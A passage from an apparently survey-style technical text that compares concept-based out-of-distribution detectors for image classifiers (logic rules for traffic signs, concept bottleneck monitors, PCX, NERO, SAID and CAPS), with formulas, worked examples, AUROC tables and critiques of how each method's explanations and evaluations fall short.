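$$S_{\text{logic}}(x) = \begin{cases} \sum_i \lambda_i\, \text{MSP}_i(x) & \text{if the answers obey every rule} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

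where $\text{MSP}_i$ is the softmax confidence of network $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. Suppose the networks answer "stop sign", "red" and "octagon" with confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The answers obey the rule, and with equal weights of 1/3 the score is 0.95. If the colour network answers "blue" instead, the detector flags the image however confident the networks are.

The broken rule is the reason for this alarm. If the colour network had output "red", the rule would have held and only low confidence could have raised the alarm. No separate method is needed to explain the decision afterwards, and the explanation of the last step, from the three outputs to the alarm, is faithful by construction.

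In one case, the sign classifier labelled an unrelated image "Priority Road" with 100% confidence. The colour and shape networks output "red" and "square", which broke the rule that Priority Road signs are yellow squares. The rule shows that the outputs conflict, but not which network is wrong. A user can look at the picture, and if the object is plainly yellow, the colour network made the mistake. How that network gets from pixels to "red" is still as opaque as in any other network.

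### What the rules add to detection

Kirchheim and colleagues also tested primates, with rules such as "every gibbon is a lesser ape" and "no ape is a monkey", and fruit, with rules about colour. These are the AUROCs, averaged over ten runs:

| Score | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of one classifier | 99.04% | 94.95% | 96.40% |
| Average confidence of all networks, no rules | 99.77% | 95.89% | 98.19% |
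| Rules only | 86.08% | 73.90% | 74.55% |
| Rules and confidence | 99.85% | 92.19% | 98.51% |
| ViM | 96.96% | 99.59% | 99.94% |

On traffic signs, the full method beat all the older scores, but most of its advantage over softmax confidence came from averaging several networks. The rules added only 0.08 points. On primates, the rules lowered the AUROC by 3.7 points, though the false-positive rate of 15.5% was still lower than the 22.1% for softmax confidence.

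If each of the primate system's eight networks were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would be right for only 78% of familiar images. Most mistakes break a rule, because the rules allow only 16 of 2,048 combinations. A test of OOD detection counts the resulting alarms as errors, but many were useful. The classifier had mislabelled 46.8% of the familiar images whose outputs broke a rule, compared with 18.6% of familiar images overall.

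Kirchheim and colleagues argue that adding concepts and rules tends to make the system less usable but not less safe, because it will reject more inputs. This assumes that false alarms are harmless, but a car that hands control to its driver at every faded sign may not be safe.

The rules alone give only two possible scores, so an AUROC of 86.08% means that the share of OOD images that break a rule is 72 percentage points higher than the share of familiar images that do. Up to 28% of the OOD images therefore obeyed every rule. For primates and fruit, up to about half did. The full method can still flag such images for low confidence, but the user then gets only a score, with no broken rule to explain it.

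The rules alone had an AUROC of 86.08%. Adding a network trained to recognize whether an image shows a traffic sign raised it to 99.92%. Training this network also requires images without traffic signs. Its reason, "this is not a traffic sign", is easy to check but doesn't explain what looked wrong.

The traffic-sign test used textures, scenes and everyday objects as OOD images, which often have the wrong colour or shape for a sign. An unfamiliar sign would be harder to detect. For example, the classifier might mistake a speed limit sign absent from its training data for one it was trained on. Both signs have the same colour and shape, so the answers would satisfy every rule. No rule can cover the number on the sign because the vocabulary has no concept for it.

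### Checking the objects a car detects

*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors Using Domain-Invariant Concept Bottleneck Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that checks the output of an object detector, the part of a driving system that draws boxes around objects and labels them. The monitor cuts out each box and classifies its contents with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from those predictions. The ten concepts are head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and license plate for cars. If the object detector labels a box as a person and the monitor does not, the monitor raises an alarm. An engineer can then see which parts the monitor failed to find.

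A plain bottleneck predicted concepts correctly 91% to 95% of the time on clean images. When Keser and colleagues applied nine kinds of corruption at moderate severity, including fog, snow, blur and a change of brightness, accuracy on people fell from 89.3% to between 33% and 35%, so a monitor like this would fail in bad weather, when it is most needed in a car.

They then added a filter that reduces each picture to edges and removes most effects of colour and lighting. With the filter, accuracy on people fell slightly to 87.4% on clean images but stayed between 65% and 86% on corrupted ones. The filter suits concepts such as "wheel" and "arm", but it would not work for the traffic-sign rules, which need colour.

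Without further training, the monitor missed most errors on new driving data. For one object detector on KITTI, a collection of street scenes, it caught 1% of the false pedestrian detections and 7% of the false car detections. After fine-tuning on examples of that detector's errors, it caught 95% of the false pedestrian detections and 56% of the false car detections, and 72% of its pedestrian alarms and 81% of its car alarms were correct. The fine-tuning labels recorded whether each detection was false but not whether a leg or a wheel was visible, so the output called "leg" may have become a less accurate indicator of visible legs even as the monitor got better at catching errors.

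### Unreliable concepts and missing words

The bottleneck's collapse in fog illustrates a general problem with concept-based scores. An OOD detector has to work on unfamiliar inputs, where its concept predictions are least reliable. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared concept labels from vision-language models with reference annotations. On photographs of birds, 53% of the concepts CLIP reported were present, and it found 58% of those that were. On computer-generated pictures of simple objects, the figures were 32% and 30%.

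Debole and colleagues expect CLIP to know colours and simple shapes, so they suspect it did badly because these pictures were unlike its training data. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found that CLIP handles colour well but has limited knowledge of shapes and is weak on size and position, which may be another cause. Either way, a user who reads "not a sphere" beneath an alarm has little reason to trust it. Other models did better on some images. Grounding DINO, which locates objects from a text description, reached a precision of 0.97 and found 90% of the concepts on the birds.

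A bottleneck can predict well even when its concepts are poor. One trained on CLIP's labels scored 0.96 out of 1 for recognizing a particular object in the computer-generated pictures, but only 0.31 for its concepts. Another trained on the reference annotations scored 0.99 on both. Concept scores can carry information that their names don't describe, a problem called concept leakage, so the final answer may be right even when the stated concepts are wrong.

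In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that adding noise to bird photographs made the concept predictions less certain, so low confidence in the concepts could serve as a warning. But they also show why an incomplete vocabulary is hard to fix. If the named concepts don't contain enough information for the task, designers often add a bypass that carries other information to the final prediction. With noisy images, that information can be misleading. In one such model, accuracy stayed lower than on clean images even after someone had corrected every concept. The user would then see correct concepts beside a wrong answer, with no sign of what had caused the error.

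### The monitor's reason and the classifier's

Suppose an object detector labels a rubbish bin "person", and the driving monitor raises an alarm because it detects no head, arms or legs. The missing parts may be a good reason for the alarm, but they explain only the monitor's decision. The object detector's label may have come from a shadow, and its confidence may have been 99%. An engineer learns that the label is probably wrong but not why the object detector produced it, which gives little help with repairing the detector.

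Because the monitor is separate from the detector, it can catch errors that the detector makes with high confidence. It needs only the image and the detector's bounding boxes, so engineers can use it with other object detectors, and Keser and colleagues tried it with two. However, it may need fine-tuning for each detector, and the monitor and detector can still make the same mistake.

The traffic-sign system has a similar limit. A conflict between "Priority Road" and "red" explains the alarm, but not why the sign classifier reported 100% confidence. ORCA is different because the same ranking determines both its answer and its confidence. But if an engineer keeps an ordinary CLIP classifier and runs ORCA beside it, the concepts explain only ORCA's low confidence. The ordinary classifier may have been wrong for another reason.

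## Comparing an input with its class's typical concepts

The driving monitor's reasons explained only the monitor, because the object detector never used the monitor's concepts. A monitor can instead take its concepts from inside the classifier. It stores the typical concept profile for each class the classifier predicts, and flags an input whose profile differs from the one for its predicted class. If an input labeled as a flamingo is flagged, the user can see which of its concepts were unusual for that class.

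### What each concept contributed

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, proposed a method of this kind called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, or PCX. It treats each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept. Instead of the neuron's activation, it records the neuron's relevance, meaning how much the neuron contributed to the logit of the predicted class. To compute this, it starts from the logit and works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it:

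$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ passes to unit $j$ (its activation times the connecting weight), and $z_j$ is the total that unit $j$ receives. Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 4, and their weights to the "flamingo" logit are 3, 2 and 0.5. They contribute 6, 2 and 2 to a logit of 10, so their relevances are 60%, 20% and 20%. The third neuron is the most active, but its relevance is only 20% because its weight is small.

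PCX then works as follows:

1. Compute the list of relevances, $\nu$, for every training image of a class.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these lists, which describes them as a few overlapping clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. One flamingo prototype might cover birds standing in water and another might cover close-ups.
3. For a new image, compute how likely its relevances are under the mixture for the predicted class $k$. A low value is a warning.
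4. Subtract the nearest prototype from the image's relevances to see which concepts the classifier used more or less than usual.

The score in step 3 is

$$S_{\text{PCX}}(x) = \log \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}\bigl(\nu(x);\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_i^k$ is the weight of cluster $i$, $\mu_i^k$ is its prototype and $\Sigma_i^k$ is its covariance matrix.

In one example, the classifier correctly labels a flamingo, but the likelihood is slightly lower than usual. The comparison shows more relevance than usual for water and less for the colour red, and a user can confirm both by looking at the picture.

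The score depends on the covariance matrix as well as on these differences. Suppose the prototype has relevances of 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red and 0.2 for water, and the image has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Red and water both differ by 0.3, but if the amount of water varies a lot among flamingo pictures, the covariance matrix gives that difference less weight, and nearly all of the drop in likelihood may come from red. Dreyer and colleagues note that one can also inspect the covariance terms, including those for pairs of concepts, though these are harder to read. They also tested a simpler version that uses the straight-line distance to the prototype. The square of this distance is a sum with one term per concept, here 0.09 for red and 0.09 for water, so the differences account for the score exactly.

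### How well PCX detects unfamiliar images

Dreyer and colleagues tested both versions on three convolutional networks. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over the networks and four collections of OOD images:

| Score | 200 bird species | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.0% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
| Energy | 87.4% | 89.5% | 99.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8% | 64.7% | 84.3% |
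| PCX, straight-line distance | 97.1% | 80.9% | 98.8% |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0% | 87.2% | 99.1% |

PCX was clearly best on birds, while energy was slightly better on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The simpler version of PCX did almost as well as the likelihood on birds and ImageNet, so an engineer could use it there to get an exact breakdown of the score. On CIFAR-10, it scored six points lower than the likelihood.

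The averages for the older scores include some results worse than chance, which is an AUROC of 50%. With one network trained on birds, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 16.9% on pictures of scenes, so it usually rated the scenes as more bird-like than the birds. With another, the energy score had an AUROC of 47.7% on the same pictures.

PCX's success on the bird collection is surprising because Dreyer and colleagues warn that the covariance estimates become unstable with few examples, and the collection has only about 30 training images per species. The straight-line version also does well there, which suggests that most of this success doesn't depend on the covariance.

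PCX used only one prototype per class in these tests, so its likelihood is close to a Mahalanobis score computed on relevances, with a separate covariance matrix for each class. The tests are therefore better evidence for using relevances than for dividing a class into several clusters.

The OOD images were also easy to detect, because the bird networks were tested on scenes, textures and ImageNet pictures without birds, but not on unfamiliar birds. A harder experiment modelled eight animal classes from one family, such as cats, and tested detection of images from five other classes in the same family. Relevances gave an AUROC of 71% to 83%, depending on the network, and activations only 54% to 61%. The classifier had been trained on all 13 classes, so a new species of cat might be even harder to detect.

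A related method for endoscopy had mixed results. *NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) compares an image's relevances with the average for each known class. On a collection with three healthy landmarks as known classes, NERO with a small vision transformer had a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis score (92.7% against 94.5%) but a better FPR95 (19.0% against 21.9%). On a larger collection, NERO had the best AUROC with the transformer (82.0%) but not with a convolutional network (76.0%, against 79.8% for another method).

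Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 87.1% on the first collection with the transformer. Its AUROC was 51.0% in the medical comparison discussed earlier, even though that comparison used the same number of known and unknown endoscopy classes and a transformer of the same size. This gap is larger than most differences between detectors, so anyone choosing a detector for endoscopy should test it on their own trained network.

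NERO's explanations also leave out part of its score. They are four maps, each showing where in the image one of the class's four most relevant neurons responds. But the score also adds a term for the relevance of the last layer's bias, which is the same for every image, and multiplies the result by the activity of the least relevant neurons. An image could raise an alarm because of these factors even if the four maps looked normal.

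### When the typical profile is a bad one

PCX measures how far a prediction departs from the classifier's usual behaviour, which may itself be wrong. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark printed across many training images. An image with the watermark therefore looks more typical of a carton, whether or not it shows one. The detector also accepted a blurry picture of a scene that the classifier had labelled "Windsor tie". Many training pictures of ties had low resolution, so "blur" was a normal concept for that class.

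Comparing the picture with the prototype made this mistake understandable, whereas a high likelihood alone would have hidden the problem. A user who sees that the picture resembled the ties mainly because both were blurry knows not to trust the answer, and an engineer knows which training images to replace.

The method also flags some correct answers. For example, the classifier correctly labelled a photograph of an ostrich behind a fence, but the fence contributed a lot to the answer and concepts for the shape of the head were missing. This is a false alarm if the aim is to catch errors, though an engineer may still want to know that the classifier used the fence as evidence for an ostrich.

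To check that the prototypes reflect what the classifier uses, Dreyer and colleagues set the most relevant neurons to zero and measured how much the class logit fell. Removing neurons in order of relevance lowered the logit somewhat more than removing them in order of activation. This is evidence that relevance identifies neurons that matter for the classifier's answer, but the study did not measure how removing them affects the OOD score.

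A neuron can be relevant to a class and still have a misleading name. One neuron that was relevant for cartons seemed to represent spider webs, but Dreyer and colleagues suggest that it responds to thin lines, including the writing on boxes and perhaps the watermark. A user who read "spider web" beneath an alarm would look for the wrong thing. Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce this problem by separating the things that one neuron responds to.

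### SAID: sparse codes at several layers

In July 2026, Karmacharya and colleagues published such a method, Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection, or SAID. It trains a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of four layers of a finished classifier and stores the average sparse code of each class at each layer. For a new input, it computes the cosine similarity between the input's code $s_l(x)$ and the average code $\mu_{\hat y, l}$ of the predicted class, then averages over the set of layers $L$:

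$$S_{\text{SAID}}(x) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l \in L} \frac{\langle s_l(x),\, \mu_{\hat y, l}\rangle}{\lVert s_l(x)\rVert\, \lVert \mu_{\hat y, l}\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two codes have the same proportions and 0 if they share no active features. Suppose the class average at one layer is (2, 1, 0, 0). An input with the code (3, 0, 1, 0) shares the class's main feature, so its cosine is 6/(√5 × √10), or about 0.85. An input with the code (0, 1, 0, 3) scores only 0.14 because its strongest feature is never active in the class. If the first input scores 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90 at the other three layers, its overall score is 0.80.

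Changing one feature at a time shows how much each affects this score. The first input lacks feature 2, which the class normally has, and has feature 3, which the class normally lacks. Setting feature 2 to 1 would raise the cosine from 0.85 to 0.94, while setting feature 3 to zero would raise it only to 0.89, so the missing feature lowers the score more than the extra one does. Karmacharya and colleagues instead show the names of the most active features, which would not include feature 2.

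The codes are also hard to read because they contain so many active features. With the vision transformer, SAID keeps 128 of 2,048 features active at each of the two earlier layers and 384 at each of the two later ones. A score can therefore depend on 1,024 active features, of which the three most active at each layer make up only 12. Using fewer would help, but detection improved as the number rose and levelled off only above about 448 per layer.

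### Where SAID does better

Karmacharya and colleagues tested two networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, and SAID had the highest average AUROC on both. With the vision transformer, SAID reached 92.4%, while the next-best method, the Mahalanobis score, reached 89.4%. With ResNet-50, SAID reached 89.6% and ViM reached 89.3%, but SAID's FPR95 was slightly worse, at 30.5% compared with 29.3% for ViM.

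The results for the individual collections show where the transformer's gain comes from:

| OOD images | SAID AUROC | Best rival's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes resembling known ones) | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| NINCO (hand-checked new classes) | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| Textures | 95.3% | 92.5% |
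| Handwritten digits | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| COVID-19 medical images | 98.1% | 96.1% |

SAID gains most on images that look very different from ImageNet photographs. On the two collections of classes most similar to the known classes, it only matches the best competing method, and with ResNet-50 it does much worse than the largest raw logit on SSB-Hard (64.3% against 72.5%).

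Some of the gain may come from using several layers rather than from SAEs. The best layer varied with the type of shift. Earlier layers worked better for textures and corrupted photographs, and the final layer worked better for NINCO. When Karmacharya and colleagues added intermediate layers to the nearest-neighbour score, the score improved more than SAID did.

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an SAE on only the final representation of the same type of vision transformer. Using cosine similarity to the class average, they got an average AUROC of 81.4% on the five photographic collections in the table above (including textures), compared with 88.9% for SAID. SAID's extra layers probably help, though the SAEs also differ in size and sparsity.

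Their own score reached 87.3%. It takes the 15% of features that are most active for the predicted class, divides the input's values by their total to get proportions $P_i$, and compares these with the class's proportions $Q_i$:

$$D(x) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

A higher value means a less familiar input. If the class's proportions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an input with values (3, 1.5, 0.5) gets 0, while one with (2, 2, 2) gets 0.24.

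Oh and colleagues chose this score after looking at how OOD images activate the features. For example, nature photographs that the classifier labelled "plant pot" activated the main plant-pot features, but more weakly than real plant pots, and with the activity spread more evenly. They hardly activated the features of rosehip, an unrelated class. In such cases, the warning sign is the unusual strengths of the expected features, so a list of the most active features could look normal.

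Comparing an input with its predicted class can also miss errors between similar classes. Oh and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the average codes for Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies. A husky that the classifier labels "Eskimo dog" should therefore look almost as typical as a real Eskimo dog. Oh and colleagues did not examine what individual features represent, so their method explains a deviation only at the level of the whole class.

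### How SAID's features get their names

Karmacharya and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to name the features. They instructed it to summarize in one sentence what each feature detects, and gave examples such as "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web". They showed it only the top images for each feature and their activation strengths, so a name could easily be too narrow. If the top images for a thin-line feature all happen to show spider webs, "spider web" is a reasonable name, and GPT-5.5 would have no images showing that the feature also detects other thin lines.

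There is independent evidence that some SAE features match categories people use. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues looked for features whose active classes make up a complete category in a standard hierarchy of concepts, such as whales or woodwind instruments. They found 479 nearly perfect matches among 491,520 SAE features, or about one in a thousand, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions. The test misses useful features such as "blur", which is not a category of object, so the share of meaningful features may be much higher. The test also cannot show that the name given to any particular feature is right.

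### Concept agreement

Karmacharya and colleagues tested whether the features' names suited the images that activated them. They used 200 familiar images, 200 with a semantic shift and 200 with a covariate shift. For each image, they gave GPT-5.5 the names of the most active features at each layer and had it judge whether each name could apply to the image.

Concept agreement is the share of names that fit across all layers. Layer agreement is the share of layers where at least one of the top three names fits. For example, if 3, 1, 1 and 0 names fit at the four layers, concept agreement is 5/12 (42%) and layer agreement is 3/4 (75%). Familiar images had higher concept agreement than both kinds of OOD image, and the gap was larger in later layers.

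This shows that the names are not arbitrary. Shuffling them among the features should remove the advantage of familiar images, but it would not change the SAID score, because its formula does not use the names. Agreement therefore measures whether a label suits an image, not whether the labelled feature affected the score. A feature whose name suits the image may have had almost no effect on the cosine.

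The judge was also lenient, because its instructions were to reject a name only if it clearly did not describe the image or referred to something absent. A vague name such as "grid or mesh-like patterns" can fit many images, so high agreement would be weak evidence that the names are precise. The difference in agreement between familiar and OOD images is more informative, provided that the judge was equally lenient with both. The same model also wrote the names, so it may have repeated its own mistakes, and Karmacharya and colleagues do not report a comparison with human judges.

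Low agreement on OOD images can mean either that the classifier has confused the input with something else or that a feature's name is too narrow. Suppose "spiders on a spider web" is among the top names for a picture of lace. The classifier may be treating the lace as a spider web, or the feature may be responding normally to any fine mesh. The agreement test counts both as a mismatch. In the second case, the name is accurate for the photographs that produced it but misleading for the unfamiliar picture, which is where a user would need it.

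The test also groups images by whether they are familiar, not by whether SAID flagged them, so it doesn't show whether the names fit the OOD images that SAID wrongly accepted. If they did, a user reviewing those images would find nothing suspicious in the explanation.

Karmacharya and colleagues say that the pattern across layers should be read diagnostically rather than causally, because a mismatch at a late layer may result from something that went wrong earlier.

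## Perturbing a medical classifier along class concepts

Unlike SAID, which only reads a classifier's activation, CAPS (Class-conditioned Activation Perturbations) changes the activation and measures the effect on the output. Chhetri and colleagues published the method in June 2026, arguing that detectors built on opaque signals limit trust in medicine. CAPS moves an image's activation toward the typical concepts of its predicted class. The logit of that class should barely change if the image already shows those concepts, and should change more if the classifier chose the class without them.

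### From 20 features to one direction

CAPS works on a finished vision transformer and needs no OOD images:

1. Train an SAE on the transformer's final-layer activations. For each image, this is the single vector from which the classifier computes its logits.
2. For each class, average the sparse codes of its training images and pick the 20 features with the highest averages.
3. Add up the SAE directions of these 20 features and scale the sum to length one. The result is the concept vector $v$ of the class.
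4. For a new image with activation $h$, look up the concept vector of the predicted class and add it to the activation with strength $\beta$.
5. Run the rest of the network on the changed activation and record how much the predicted class's logit $\ell$ has changed.

$$\Delta \ell = \ell(h + \beta v) - \ell(h)$$

Suppose the logit for "pylorus" rises from 9.0 to 9.1 for one image and from 9.0 to 9.6 for another. The image with the larger change seems less familiar, even if both have the same softmax confidence. Here the score is $-\Delta\ell$, the negative of the change in the logit.

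### Why familiar images react less

Only one operation stands between the final activation and the last layer's weights. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

LayerNorm rescales every centred activation to the same length, keeping its direction and discarding its size. If the activation already points in the class direction, adding more of that direction only lengthens it, and LayerNorm removes the extra length. If it points elsewhere, the addition turns it toward the class and raises the logit.

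To see how large the change is, let $w$ be the weights of the predicted class, $d$ the number of entries in the activation, and $\theta$ the angle between the centred activation and $v$. Assume that $\beta$ is small and that the entries of $v$ average zero. Adding $\beta v$ then does two things:

1. It adds $\beta v$ to the top of the fraction, which raises the logit by $\beta\, w^{\top}v / \sigma(h)$.
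2. It changes the standard deviation by a factor of about $1 + \beta\cos\theta / (\sigma(h)\sqrt{d})$. If the activation already points toward $v$, this means dividing by a larger number, which lowers the logit by about $\beta\, \ell \cos\theta / (\sigma(h)\sqrt{d})$.

Together these give

$$\Delta\ell \approx \frac{\beta}{\sigma(h)}\left[\, w^{\top}v - \frac{\ell\,\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d}} \,\right]$$

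which agrees with the formula that Chhetri and colleagues derive. (Both leave out the scale and offset that LayerNorm usually learns in training.) A familiar image tends to have a large logit and a small angle to the concept vector, so the subtraction cancels much of the gain.

Here is an example with four dimensions, where $w$ and $v$ are both (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. Each activation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

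| Activation | Logit before | $\cos\theta$ | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.5β |
| (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) | 0 | 0 | β |

The activation (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) points exactly along the concept vector, so its logit does not change at any perturbation strength. The activation (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) is at a right angle to the concept vector, and its logit rises by the full strength. This second activation could still get this class label if the other classes had even lower logits.

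In this example the bracket equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$, so the score behaves much like an angle to a class direction. The score also depends on the size of the activation. Doubling the last activation to (0, 0, 2.83, −2.83) leaves the angle unchanged but halves the change in the logit.

The formula also shows that CAPS depends on LayerNorm. Many convolutional classifiers multiply their final features directly by the class weights, so adding $\beta v$ to those features would change the logit by $\beta\, w^{\top}v$ for every image with the same predicted class. The differences that CAPS measures between such images therefore come from the normalization, and a small change does not by itself mean that the classifier relied on the concepts.

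A similar angle can serve as an OOD score without any concepts. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) builds on the tendency of a network's features to gather around one direction per class during training. Once the average of all training features is subtracted, that direction roughly matches the class's weights in the last layer. The score combines the angle between an image's features and the predicted class's weights with a term for the size of the features. In one example with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 94.4%, against 91.3% for softmax confidence.

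### Results on three medical collections

Chhetri and colleagues tested CAPS on three kinds of medical image. For retinal scans, the familiar classes were healthy eyes and eyes with abnormal new blood vessels, and the OOD classes were diabetic swelling and drusen (small deposits under the retina). For tissue slides, the OOD classes were colorectal cancer and cancer-associated stroma (a supporting tissue), and the other tissue types were familiar. For endoscopy images, the familiar classes were the healthy cecum (the start of the large intestine), pylorus and Z-line (where the gullet meets the stomach), and the five OOD classes included polyps and ulcerative colitis.

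| Images | CAPS AUROC | CAPS FPR95 | Best rival's AUROC | Best rival's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 93.67% | 24.80% | 90.24% (Mahalanobis) | 28.45% (Mahalanobis) |
| Tissue slides | 95.28% | 23.17% | 94.67% (NECO) | 23.74% (energy) |
| Endoscopy | 79.58% | 55.38% | 84.10% (Mahalanobis) | 40.68% (Mahalanobis) |

CAPS has a clear lead on retinal scans, but on tissue slides it is only 0.6 points ahead of NECO, a score based on the geometry of the features. The comparison gives one figure per method, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a lead that small may not hold after retraining.

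On endoscopy, CAPS had a lower AUROC than both the Mahalanobis score and ViM, and it would accept more than half of the OOD images at the usual threshold. Chhetri and colleagues suspect that the SAE learned poor concepts because this collection has only 2,400 training images (800 per class), while the others have 63,520 and 75,237. To compensate, they had first trained the SAE on a large separate collection of endoscopy images. The endoscopy results also varied noticeably with the number of concepts and the perturbation strength, which they attribute to the same cause.

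This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by training the retinal SAE on 800 scans per class and checking whether CAPS then does as badly on retinal scans. Another possible cause is that $\Delta\ell$ depends on the predicted class's logit, and the largest logit was a poor detector on the endoscopy network.

All three tests used new classes from the same collections. Chhetri and colleagues cite differences in imaging protocols and patients as reasons to want a detector, but they did not test covariate shift. These results therefore don't show whether CAPS would flag a familiar disease on a new scanner, or whether it should.

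### NERO, the relevance-based predecessor

CAPS has a predecessor in NERO, the 2025 method that compares an image's relevances with class averages. Chhetri and colleagues give each neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer the relevance

$$r_j = \sum_c \frac{a_j w_{jc}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kc}}\; \hat y_c$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{jc}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $\hat y_c$ is the network's output for that class. The sum in the denominator includes the bias, which the method treats as an extra neuron. NERO then does the following:

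1. Reduce the training images' lists of relevances to their main directions of variation and average them for each class.
2. Find the distance $D$ from the new image's relevances to the nearest class average.
3. Add the relevance of the bias, $r_\beta$, with a weight $\lambda$ that puts it on the same scale as the distance.
4. Multiply by $F$, the total activity of the least relevant neurons, on the theory that signs of unfamiliarity appear in neurons the classifier hardly uses.

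$$S = (D + \lambda |r_\beta|)\, F$$

A high value means an unfamiliar image.

It is doubtful that $r_j$ measures a neuron's contribution to the prediction. If $\hat y_c$ is a logit, it equals the sum in the denominator and the two cancel, which leaves $r_j = a_j \sum_c w_{jc}$. A neuron with weights of 3, −3 and 0 for three classes then gets a relevance of zero, although it strongly affects the choice between the first two. NERO's distance would then be a distance between ordinary features, each multiplied by a fixed number. PCX avoids this problem because it starts from the predicted class alone.

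The same cancellation would make the bias relevance identical for every image. Yet Chhetri and colleagues found that the bias relevance helped separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so they may have used softmax probabilities for $\hat y_c$ instead of logits. In public peer review, a reviewer asked for results without the bias term. Chhetri and colleagues replied that including it had consistently improved detection and promised to add the experiments to the final version. The published paper explains the term at greater length but does not include those experiments.

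When NERO correctly flagged a polyp, a class the classifier had not learned, its heat maps showed the neurons most relevant to the pylorus responding weakly and diffusely across the image. On a real pylorus, the same neurons responded strongly around the landmark. A user can see this difference but has to guess what each neuron represents.

In the NERO paper's tests on the smaller endoscopy collection, NERO had the lowest FPR95 with both ResNet-18 and the transformer, at 28.8% against 35.4% for the next best method. It did not keep this advantage in the CAPS comparison, where Chhetri and colleagues used other networks. Its AUROC there was 76.6% on endoscopy, 76.8% on retinal scans and 74.4% on tissue slides, where it ranked last of the 13 methods.

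### What one clinician saw

CAPS should improve on heat maps because a person can name its features. The argument for it combines three claims that each need their own evidence: the features look meaningful to a clinician, OOD images lack them, and the score works because the features are meaningful.

To test whether the features look meaningful, Chhetri and colleagues collected the validation images that most strongly activated each class's 20 features and grouped them into clusters. They added outliers, OOD images that the classifier had confidently assigned to the class even though its features were almost inactive. They then asked a blinded clinical expert to say what the images in a cluster had in common and pick out any that did not belong.

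The expert recognized bile reflux, fecal staining, and anatomical landmarks such as the pyloric opening and the opening of the appendix. The expert also picked out the OOD images and noted that they lacked the features the other images shared.

This is good evidence that some SAE features correspond to things a clinician can name. But only one expert reviewed the clusters, and Chhetri and colleagues don't report how many were reviewed or how many features had no clear meaning. The images were also the ones with the highest activations, so "pyloric opening" may be too narrow a name, as with SAID's features.

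The paper names markers only for endoscopy, where CAPS performed worst and where the researchers suspect that the concepts are poor. If an expert can recognize a feature as the pyloric opening and the detector still does badly, recognizable features are not enough for good detection. The paper names no markers for retinal scans and tissue slides, where CAPS did best.

### Do unfamiliar images lack the features?

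Chhetri and colleagues chose the outliers in the clinician's review for their low activation, so the review cannot show that OOD images generally lack the features. They would have excluded a polyp that strongly activated the pylorus features. The clinician may also have picked out a polyp among pictures of the pylorus because it looked different overall, and only then noticed which landmark was absent.

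A comparison across the whole tissue-slide collection gives better evidence that OOD images match the class's features less well on average. The activations of familiar slides were closer in direction to the concept vector than those of OOD slides, and Chhetri and colleagues report similar trends for the other two collections. However, the concept vector is a sum of 20 directions, so a lower match could mean that a few features are missing or that all of them are somewhat weak.

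For photographs, the "plant pot" example suggests that the concept is weakly present rather than absent, and Oh and colleagues found the same pattern on average across all ImageNet classes. They argue that the classifier chose the class because of this partial match. If the same is true of medical images, a clinician who reads "no pyloric opening" beneath an alarm might find something in the image that resembles one. "Weak match to pyloric opening" would then be more accurate but harder to check.

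### The missing control

The score may work for reasons unrelated to the features' meanings, even if those meanings are clear and OOD images match the features less well. Running the same detector with directions that have no particular meaning would test this. Chhetri and colleagues report no such control. They varied only the number of concepts and the strength of the perturbation.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which measures the share of a class's images whose class score rises when the activation moves in a direction learned for a concept. Because one can learn a direction from any set of images, even random ones, the paper recommends learning the concept's direction many times, typically 500, against different random images, and accepting the concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes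 a version that compares the concept's TCAV scores with those of directions learned from random images alone.

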